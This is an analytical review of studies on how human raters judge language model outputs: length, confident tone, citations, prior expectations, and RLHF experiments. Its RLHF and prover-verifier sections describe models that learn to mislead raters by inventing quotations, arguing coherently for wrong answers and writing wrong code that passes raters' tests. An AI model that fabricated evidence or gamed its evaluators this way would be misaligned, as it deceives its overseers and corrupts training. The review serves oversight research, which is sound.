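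If the padded version beat the original, the raters must have liked the length or what they took it to mean. Comparing the two longer versions would test comprehension more directly, because raters could not choose between them by length. Raters who read and understood both should usually prefer the one with more information. If they chose it only half the time, they either hadn't noticed the difference or hadn't cared about it. The researchers could ask them afterwards which of the added details they had seen.

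Formatting would be easier to test, because researchers can remove headings and bullet points without changing the wording. A preference for the formatted version would not prove that raters had neglected the content, since good formatting makes a text easier to understand. A more revealing test would be to put a mistake in the formatted version and measure how often raters still preferred it.

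## How confident wording and citations affect ratings

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues varied how confident responses sounded, and Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, planted mistakes in them. The responses came from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The experiments are therefore outdated as evidence about models, but they are still useful evidence about raters because the researchers controlled how the responses differed.

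### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues first examined what a single overall score captures. They used prompts that asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Raters on Prolific scored the responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a separate group marked the same responses for ten kinds of error. Six of the ten lowered the overall score, and refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. They concluded that a single score covers most kinds of error fairly well.

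The other four kinds of error each occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, so the analysis had little chance of detecting their effect. It used Lasso, a type of regression that sets weak effects to zero. With the researchers' penalty setting of 0.01 and the standard formula, a kind of error found in 1% of responses gets no weight unless it lowers the score by more than about one point (0.01 / (0.01 × 0.99)).

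Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered the overall score, but by much less than refusals did. Different people scored quality and marked errors, so the quality raters may have overlooked these errors, or noticed them and not minded much.

In the second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Two more asked for very simple or very complex language. Two groups of raters then scored or marked 1,500 responses as before, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses sounded. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

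Raters found fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of responses when the model was instructed to be cautious.

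Tone had no significant effect on how often raters reported contradictions or irrelevant material. Raters can find these faults without outside knowledge, so they may rely on tone mainly when a judgment requires such knowledge. But they missed more misrepresentations of the request when the response was worded confidently, although they could have caught these by comparing the response with the prompt. Confident wording therefore seems to make people less careful even about things they could check on the screen. The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checking, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

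The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is high, but it exaggerates how much tone alone affects ratings. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly. The cautious instruction led to the lowest scores, but it also changed what the responses said, because it asked the models to act as if they were unfamiliar with the topic. One model, asked for a sloe gin recipe under this instruction, wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who understood that response would have good reason to give it a low score.

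### Planted mistakes

Wu and Aji chose 40 questions that most people could answer without special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions contained factual errors, and others contained the mistakes of someone learning English. Each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50.

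A group of 377 Mechanical Turk workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of versions in both orders. They had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. A second group of 20 raters, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The researchers called them experts, although they were not specialists in the topics.

The results are Elo scores. If one version scores d points more than another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

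1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Applying this formula to the published scores shows how often raters should prefer the long correct answer to each flawed one:

| Opponent of the long correct answer | Correct answer wins, Mechanical Turk | Correct answer wins, graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
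| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct but half as long | 67% | 68% |

The workers penalized brevity most, and they penalized major factual errors about as much as bad grammar. The scores imply that the workers would choose a long answer full of major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, while the graduates would choose the short correct answer 69% of the time.

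Random clicking by the workers can't fully explain the difference between the two groups. Guessing would have pulled all the workers' percentages towards 50% and so reduced their penalty for brevity, but that penalty was almost the same in both groups. The workers therefore had a definite preference for longer answers and a much weaker one for true answers. But each version appeared in only about 33 of the graduates' comparisons, so the smaller differences in their column could be due to chance.

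Some of the minor errors, such as made-up names like that of a meditation guide called John Zen, were nearly impossible to notice, because a rater can't be expected to look up every name. The major errors were much more obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga, which should raise doubts in anyone who reads it with a little care.

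The workers may also have noticed the errors and decided that a detailed answer was still more useful. Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Workers who had noticed the errors but cared more about detail should then have marked the answers down for accuracy. The separate questions did not significantly improve the workers' judgments, so the workers had probably missed many of the errors. Their general impression of an answer may also have influenced their accuracy ratings, as Hosking and colleagues suspect it does when raters judge specific errors.

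### Citations as a test of checking

Citations allow a more direct test of whether people check what they read. A response with a citation looks well supported, but only someone who knows the source or opens it can tell whether it is. A rater can fully comprehend a response without knowing or opening the source, but raters who reward citations that don't support anything are responding to a surface feature.

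Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes for *Search Arena* between March and May 2025, in a section of Chatbot Arena where the models could search the web. They added response features to the Bradley–Terry model, as in LMSYS's style control. Responses with more citations tended to win. The weight on citations was 0.209, so for two equally strong models, one extra unit of citations raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

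Miroyan and colleagues tested whether ratings depend on whether a citation supports its claim. They used a language model to divide the responses in about 800 conversations into claims and to label each cited web page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so each raised the chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. They conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be swayed by the mere presence of citations.

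There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. In the examples of "irrelevant" citations that the researchers examined, some sources were loosely related to the claim, some claims went slightly beyond the source, and the model had made up some connections. A user who opened a loosely related page might reasonably have been satisfied. Responses that make more claims also tend to contain more citations of both kinds, so users who like specific claims would make both weights positive even if they ignored the citations. The researchers point out that the study is purely correlational.

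The sample is also small for this purpose. With 800 conversations and standardized features, each weight would have a standard error of at least about 0.07, so the true difference between the weights estimated at 0.29 and 0.27 could plausibly be as large as 0.2. Even so, users clearly didn't penalize irrelevant citations as one would expect if they regularly opened them and cared about what they found.

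Users' preferences varied with the kind of source a response cited, though users may have been reacting to some other difference between the responses. They preferred responses that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred a response with more recent information from a news outlet to one based on Wikipedia. The more recent information was visible in the response itself, so this user may never have looked at the sources.

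### Researchers as raters

In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They began with 102 raters, all researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave each an hour of training. For every question, two models received the same excerpts from papers and wrote responses with citations. The site removed headings, bold text and other formatting to make the responses look alike. The data contain 20,832 votes.

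The language model o4-mini sorted the citations into two groups, those that supported the response and those that were irrelevant or contradicted it. The weights can be set beside the ones from Search Arena, though each study scaled its features on its own data:

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
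| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

On SciArena, one extra unit of bad citations lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 46%. This penalty is small, but it is in the desired direction. The number of citations had little effect.

Other results suggest that these raters had substantive reasons for their votes. When Zhao and colleagues asked raters to judge 400 pairs again after at least two weeks, the raters gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. Yet o3, the best of the language models the team tested at picking the winning responses, was right in only 65.1% of cases. Predictions of votes in Prolific's data and in PRISM were about as accurate, but the raters there might have been choosing almost at random. The researchers on SciArena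 clearly were not, since they repeated nearly all their verdicts. They also did not habitually pick the longer response, since that would have produced a much larger weight on length.

The 94% figure comes from the trained group, so it may not apply to everyone who uses the site. When three of the study's authors reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

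### Repeated sources and mismatched references

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, published a closer analysis in August 2026. They used 12,249 votes from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which 31 raters with PhD-level training compared responses to scientific questions. Raters could look at the cited sources in both. The analysis separated the number of citations from their diversity, which it measured as

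diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of a response's citations that go to a particular source. If a response cites one paper four times, its diversity is 0. If it cites four papers once each, its diversity is 2.

Hou and colleagues found that a response's chance of winning on SciArena was 1.8 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of diversity and 3.5 points lower for each standard deviation of citation count. The second figure seems to conflict with the small positive weight that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations. The difference may arise because Hou and colleagues held diversity, length and content constant. A response that gains citations without becoming more diverse is mostly citing the same sources again, which raters may have found repetitive. Hou and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover whether the citations supported the claims, so it doesn't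 test the finding that researchers prefer well-attributed responses.

ResearchQA examined mismatches between a response's numbered citations and its reference list, such as a citation to source 7 when the list has only six entries. Each standard deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point drop in the response's chance of winning (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 17.0). Four language models that judged the same pairs showed no significant penalty.

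Raters could see a mismatch without opening any source, so the penalty does not show that they checked whether the references supported the claims. If raters did notice the mismatches, they must have compared the text with a list at the very end, which many of the raters in PreferRead might not have reached. But all 169 pairs compared the same two models, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote each response. If one model produced more mismatches and was also worse in other ways, the same penalty could have appeared even if raters noticed no mismatches.

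### Random citations and trust

None of these studies varied the citations to see how raters would react. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) did so in a randomized experiment, but it measured trust in single answers, not preferences between two. In March 2024, 303 people on Prolific each typed in ten questions of their own, received ChatGPT answers cut to three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

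The experiment randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Some of those who saw citations got links to pages that a Google search found for the answer, and others got links from earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

Answers with valid citations scored 0.394 points higher than answers without any. Answers with random citations scored 0.268 points lower than those with valid ones. Answers with five citations did not score significantly higher than answers with one.

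Ding and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. Answers with random citations scored only 0.126 points higher than answers with no citations (0.394 versus 0.268). Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The lower trust in random citations is also hard to explain. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and without checking they could not tell whether a citation was random. When participants checked random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below answers with valid citations. If a tenth of the answers lost 0.7 points each, the average would fall by 0.07, only about a quarter of the reported difference. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't trust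 later answers any less, so lingering suspicion can't account for the rest.

The remaining difference may have arisen by chance, because the analysis counts ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, and some people rate everything highly. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.3, the true standard errors are nearly twice the published ones (√(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9). The benefit of valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

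The experiment is evidence that people trust an answer more when it has citations, and that they rarely check those citations. Participants who did check tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

### Why researchers and general users may differ

Raters' expertise is the most obvious explanation for the contrast between SciArena and Search Arena. SciArena's citations give authors and years, and a researcher may know from these alone that a paper is about something else. A general user has to read an unfamiliar web page to find out what it is about.

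Expertise could also produce this result even if raters never checked the citations. A rater who knows the field well may reject a response because it makes a false claim. False claims are less likely to have a source that supports them, so responses with bad citations would lose more often. The weight of −0.154 would then reflect the rater's knowledge of the subject.

The raters' reasons for taking part may also matter. SciArena's first raters had been trained and knew they were building a research dataset. Search Arena's users could choose whether to vote, but they had asked their own questions, and some presumably needed the answers, which gave them a good reason to check sources. Differences in care might also explain part of Wu and Aji's results, since the graduates were not specialists but judged major errors much more harshly than the Mechanical Turk workers who rated the same answers.

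Users also ask the two sites different kinds of questions. More than 80% of the questions on SciArena were requests to explain a concept, the state of research in an area or its open problems. For these questions, the papers are a large part of what the user wants to know. Search Arena's users asked for recommendations, advice and creative writing as well as facts, and a loosely related link can still help someone choosing a laptop. Ding and colleagues found no type of question that made people significantly more likely to check citations, but people had checked only 193 answers in their data.

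Finally, language models sorted the citations in both studies, and they did so differently. On SciArena the irrelevant citations share a category with the contradicting ones, so raters might have punished only the contradictions. Labelling errors are another possibility, because they make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they are. If a share e of each label is wrong, the observed difference between the weights is about

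(1 − 2e) × true difference

On SciArena the difference was 0.309. For errors alone to shrink it to the 0.02 found in Search Arena, e would have to be about 47%, which is close to labelling at random. Miroyan and colleagues validated their labels, so an error rate that high is very unlikely. Labelling errors may contribute to the contrast, but they can't be the main reason for it.

I think the evidence suggests that expertise matters most, but no study has compared the two kinds of rater on the same responses. An experiment could compare them by replacing the references in one response of each pair with irrelevant ones and leaving its text unchanged. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that act as judges. When they altered the references in a response, for example by shuffling the words in the titles, the models became less likely to choose it. With human raters, researchers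 could also record who opened the links, to learn whether raters who ignored a bad citation had failed to check it or had checked it and not cared.

### Expectations set before the first response

Raters may also have an opinion of the model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much such opinions matter by giving 162 people on Prolific one of six GPT or Claude models to use. Before starting, each person saw a page that named a model and showed scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third saw a page for a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5, and the rest saw a page for a weaker one.

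Participants rated the model before and after using it for three tasks, which were recreating an image, writing a message to a recruiter and inventing funny acronyms. The first ratings followed the description:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

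After the tasks, people who had expected a strong model lowered their ratings and people who had expected a weak one raised theirs. The gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The people with high expectations were using weaker models on average, because the best model in the family could not be oversold and the worst could not be undersold. If ratings had come to depend only on how well the models worked, the people with low expectations should have ended up giving higher ratings.

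GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on which model participants actually used, not on how it was described. These scores also didn't predict how a participant's opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved most among people who said that the model had met their expectations and who had become more confident in working with it. Morabito and colleagues take this as evidence that experience matters more than output. But someone who says a model exceeded their expectations has almost said that their opinion of it improved, so a strong association is unsurprising. The finished work is also an imperfect measure of what the model contributed, because a participant could fix a poor draft.

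On the acronym task, how the model was described also affected how much people relied on it. People who thought the model was strong submitted acronyms about twice as similar to its wording as those submitted by people who thought it was weak. Perhaps people saw less need to improve what the model had written when they thought it was strong.

Morabito and colleagues argue that preference data for public leaderboards measure users' expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because participants rated a single model and were told its name. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, the models are unnamed, so high expectations of AI in general would benefit both responses equally and wouldn't change which one users choose. Expectations can favour one response only if the user guesses which model wrote it, perhaps from its style, or sees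 some other sign of quality, such as the longer loading times that Scale AI found users preferred.

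## How often raters accept wrong answers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters accepted wrong responses from a model before and after RLHF. They used questions with known answers so that they could count the raters' mistakes. The raters judged each response as right or wrong instead of choosing between two, so these are not preference ratings. But a rater who can't recognize a wrong answer when looking for one probably won't penalize it much in a comparison either.

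### Correctness, human judgment and the training score

Wen and colleagues distinguish true correctness, which is what the developer wants, from the judgment of a rater with limited time. They distinguish both from the score that training maximizes, which is an automated approximation of the rater's judgment, such as a reward model's output.

RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score, which imitates raters' approval. If raters trust any argument that contains a quotation, and the reward model scores such arguments highly, RLHF can increase approval by training the language model to add quotations, real or invented, even if no more of its responses are correct.

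One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and a model had to pick one and argue for it. The right answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. The model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages.

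The other task was to write programs that solved problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated one. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the simulated reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. The programming model also had 7 billion parameters.

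Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All had completed a practice round, after which the researchers dropped anyone who was careless, cheated or agreed with everything. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

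### What happened to the error rates

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but raters approved more of their responses and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
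| Programs, simulated reward | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that raters judged correct.

With two options, a rater who guesses is wrong 50% of the time, so an error rate of 40.8% is poor. If raters know some of the answers and guess the rest, the share they know is

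1 − 2 × 0.408 = 18%

Raters therefore understood the passages poorly before RLHF began. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the raters had three minutes, all of which they used. They could look for a quotation or skim a few paragraphs, but not read the whole text. Many may have understood the model's argument but not had time to check it.

The students who judged programs did not do much better. In their 2026 conference critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-evaluated the programming model and found that about 35% of its programs were correct before RLHF. A rater who rejected every program without looking would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The students' error rate was slightly below that figure before RLHF and clearly above it afterwards.

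Training with the task-specific reward model raised the error rate to 58.5%. Raters who ignored the content and guessed would be wrong only about half the time, so the arguments must have led some raters away from the right answer.

The raters also did not simply become more generous. If the models were correct exactly as often as before, the published changes show where the additional approvals went. In the task-specific condition, approvals of wrong answers rose by

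(6.0 + 15.6) / 2 = 10.8 points

as a share of all answers, while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8 points. With the general reward model, about 8.4 of the 9.4 additional points were approvals of wrong answers. For programs, practically all of them were.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Wen and colleagues examined the reasons raters gave for their verdicts to see what had changed after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. In one case it first argued for option A and then for option B, and the rater noticed. After RLHF, it argued for the same wrong option throughout. The raters had evidently been checking whether arguments were coherent, and this check stopped catching wrong answers once the model defended them coherently.

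The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but it did so more convincingly afterward. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong option with made-up quotations full of figures about economic returns, and a rater cited the figures as a reason to agree. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. A rater who looked up such a sentence would find it in the passage and might become more convinced of the wrong answer.

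After RLHF, wrong programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Raters therefore relied more on running tests, which RLHF had made the wrong programs more likely to pass. In one pair of wrong programs, the one from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was in a small function where a reader could find it. The one from after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the rater wrote. Programs from after RLHF also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

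### How reliable the numbers are

Raters worked at least as hard on outputs produced after RLHF. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on them (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the condition, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The sampling makes the overall error rates less precise. For each condition, Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions: 100 that both models answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then reweighted the verdicts to match the real mixture. If the models differed on half of all questions, those 50 questions count as much as the other 200 together. In that case, with one verdict per answer, each error rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rise from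 40.8% to 48.2%, taken alone, could be due to chance. The false positive rates are more reliable because they needed no reweighting. With roughly 100 wrong answers in each group, their increases are about 2.7 to 3.5 times their standard errors.

After RLHF, more raters of passages said they were completely sure that a wrong answer was right, but their confidence is harder to interpret because the pay scheme rewarded claims of certainty. A rater who had no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure, and $2 by answering "unsure." "Unsure" also counted as a rejection, so some of the increase in false positives may come from raters who moved from "unsure" to weak agreement.

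Another weakness is that the reward for programs was simulated, without using any human ratings. A model trained to pass the easiest tests will write programs that pass easy tests, including the ones raters think of. Still, the simulated reward imitated these raters fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that between raters and true correctness (0.49). But the experiment didn't test whether a reward model trained on ratings of programs would have had the same effect.

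As a control, the researchers trained models directly on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with training on imitated judgments. On the passage questions, the models' arguments were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". This supports the idea that the models learned to persuade from the training score, but it doesn't explain why that score was so far from correctness.

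### The missing passages

Chandna and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined the code. The training software cut each passage after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage length. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the text that was left insufficient to settle the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Because the language model rarely had enough text to find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could reward little besides sounding more convincing.

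The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original setup, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions and wrote an argument for it. They then switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

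They attribute the original training failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their own results contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have contributed. The model may still have been learning to persuade, since its reward rose while its accuracy stayed at chance.

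Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. A model with 72% accuracy still answers 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether those errors became harder to detect during training. Chandna and colleagues also retrained only the version with the general reward model. For programs, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. However, in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

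In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original researchers argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. The second argument has some merit, since three minutes is too short to read the passage. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question, which a developer would normally try to avoid. The original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the consequences.

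The study is therefore much better evidence about raters than about RLHF as companies practise it. Experienced readers with a financial incentive to be right accepted up to 70% of the wrong arguments, regardless of how those arguments were produced. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is when the feedback comes from paid raters.

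### Stronger models

Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly. GPT-4o got at least 92% of the QuALITY questions right when Chandna and colleagues gave it the full passages. If a model is right 95% of the time and raters accept 70% of its wrong answers, only 3.5% of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. For a model that is right half the time, the figure is 35%. The false positive rate therefore matters most on tasks that are difficult for both the model and the rater.

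In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested a related form of training on models from the GPT-4 family. When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school mathematics problems, its solutions became more accurate but harder for people to check in limited time. They then trained a model to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept, and people also became worse at judging those solutions. So a model that learns to fool an automatic judge can also get better at fooling people, as Wen and colleagues suppose. But this model was rewarded for deception, whereas ordinary RLHF is not meant to reward it.

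Kirchner's team also found a remedy, which was to reward the model for correct solutions that the smaller model accepted. People then judged its solutions more accurately as training went on, though it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, but it leaves human evaluation to future work.

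*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people judge a recent model's arguments, but not how RLHF changes them. Participants recruited on Prolific chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a single statement, which was false about half the time. Participants' accuracy was 51.3% before they read the arguments and 48.8% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the model was far more capable than the one in the passage experiment.

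### More time, practice and expertise

The right answers in QuALITY come from people who had no time limit, so readers can evidently work them out from the text. Nobody has measured how quickly the false positive rate falls as raters get more time. Researchers could test this by showing the same wrong answers to raters randomly assigned three, ten or thirty minutes. If the rate stayed high at thirty minutes, the arguments would be misleading people who had read the passage, a more serious failure than misleading people who lacked the time to read it.

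In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to fact-check single sentences from Gemini responses, using the web. In the first round, 475 raters agreed with the reference labels 75.1% of the time. In a later round, raters from the same pool, who had more practice by then, agreed 82.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the raters also slowed down, from 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round to 13.0 in the later one. The comparison is rough because the later figure is an average that includes raters who had AI assistance to read. Some of the gain may come from spending more time on each sentence, and some from weaker raters not returning.

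Majority verdicts were also more accurate than those of single raters in the first round (80.6% versus 75.1%). But a majority vote cancels only random error. If each rater has a 58.5% chance of being wrong, as in the task-specific condition, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be wrong 66% of the time.

The effect of expertise is less clear. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled raters, and list this as a limitation. Wu and Aji's graduates rejected answers with major factual errors far more often than Mechanical Turk workers did, which suggests that skill and care can matter a lot. For programs, the best indication is how long experts take. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used contractors from the pool OpenAI employs to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' experience in Python. They took about 50 minutes to review one answer, and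 could run the code and consult manuals. Writing a review takes longer than giving a verdict, but the students' ten-minute limit was probably much tighter than the conditions some paid experts work under.

### Critiques, evidence and debate

Written critiques that point out possible mistakes can also help raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who received a model's critiques found more flaws in about the same time and gave the responses lower scores. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) puts the gain at about 50%. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, and raters rewrote only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. Raters who find more flaws don't necessarily give more correct verdicts, because a longer list of small complaints can also count against a correct answer.

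More recent studies measured accuracy directly:

| Study | Help | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, hard factual claims | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), mathematics | Two answers from a model | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| Same study, mathematics | Two critiques in addition to the answers | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | Debate between two copies of a model | 41.3% | 57.6% |
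| Same study, science and technology | One model arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The mathematics figures come from *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, by a different team from the one behind the RLHF experiment. Its 32 raters, most of them experienced, answered multiple-choice exam questions either alone or after reading answers from the model Qwen2.5-72B. The answers helped greatly, and raters who read them did slightly better than the model, which got 63.3% right, perhaps because raters who see two conflicting answers know where to look. Adding critiques of the answers raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. Critiques were more useful in an English reading test with a weaker model, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.2%.

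In a debate, one copy of the model defends the true statement and the other the false one, so a rater sees the case for and against each claim. Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in accuracy from debate but not from one-sided advice. However, the debate group started from a much lower level and finished only about 9 points above the other group. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups that small. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points and one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that seeing the opposing case helps.

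Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a short debate on their hardest sentences, those on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The only help that significantly improved overall accuracy was a list of search results with quotations from the sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI had reached the right verdict, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI had reached the wrong one, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it.

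Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised their accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the later round, when raters were more practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full report, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than those who worked alone.

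## What reward models learn from ratings based on surface impressions

Raters made many mistakes even when they had search results or an opposing argument to read. These mistakes matter more for RLHF if they are systematic, because systematic errors can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order, while random errors make it less certain.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that a share P of raters would pick response A over response B if nobody slipped, and that random slips, such as misclicks, reverse a share ε of the ratings. A recorded vote for A is then either an intended vote for A or a reversed vote for B, so the recorded share is

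(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)P + ε

With P = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68, so A still wins. Subtracting one half from the recorded share shows why:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

As long as slips affect fewer than half of the ratings, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, and the response that was ahead stays ahead, but by less. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, instead of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. More ratings will overcome this random error, but it takes nearly four times as many to be equally sure that A is ahead.

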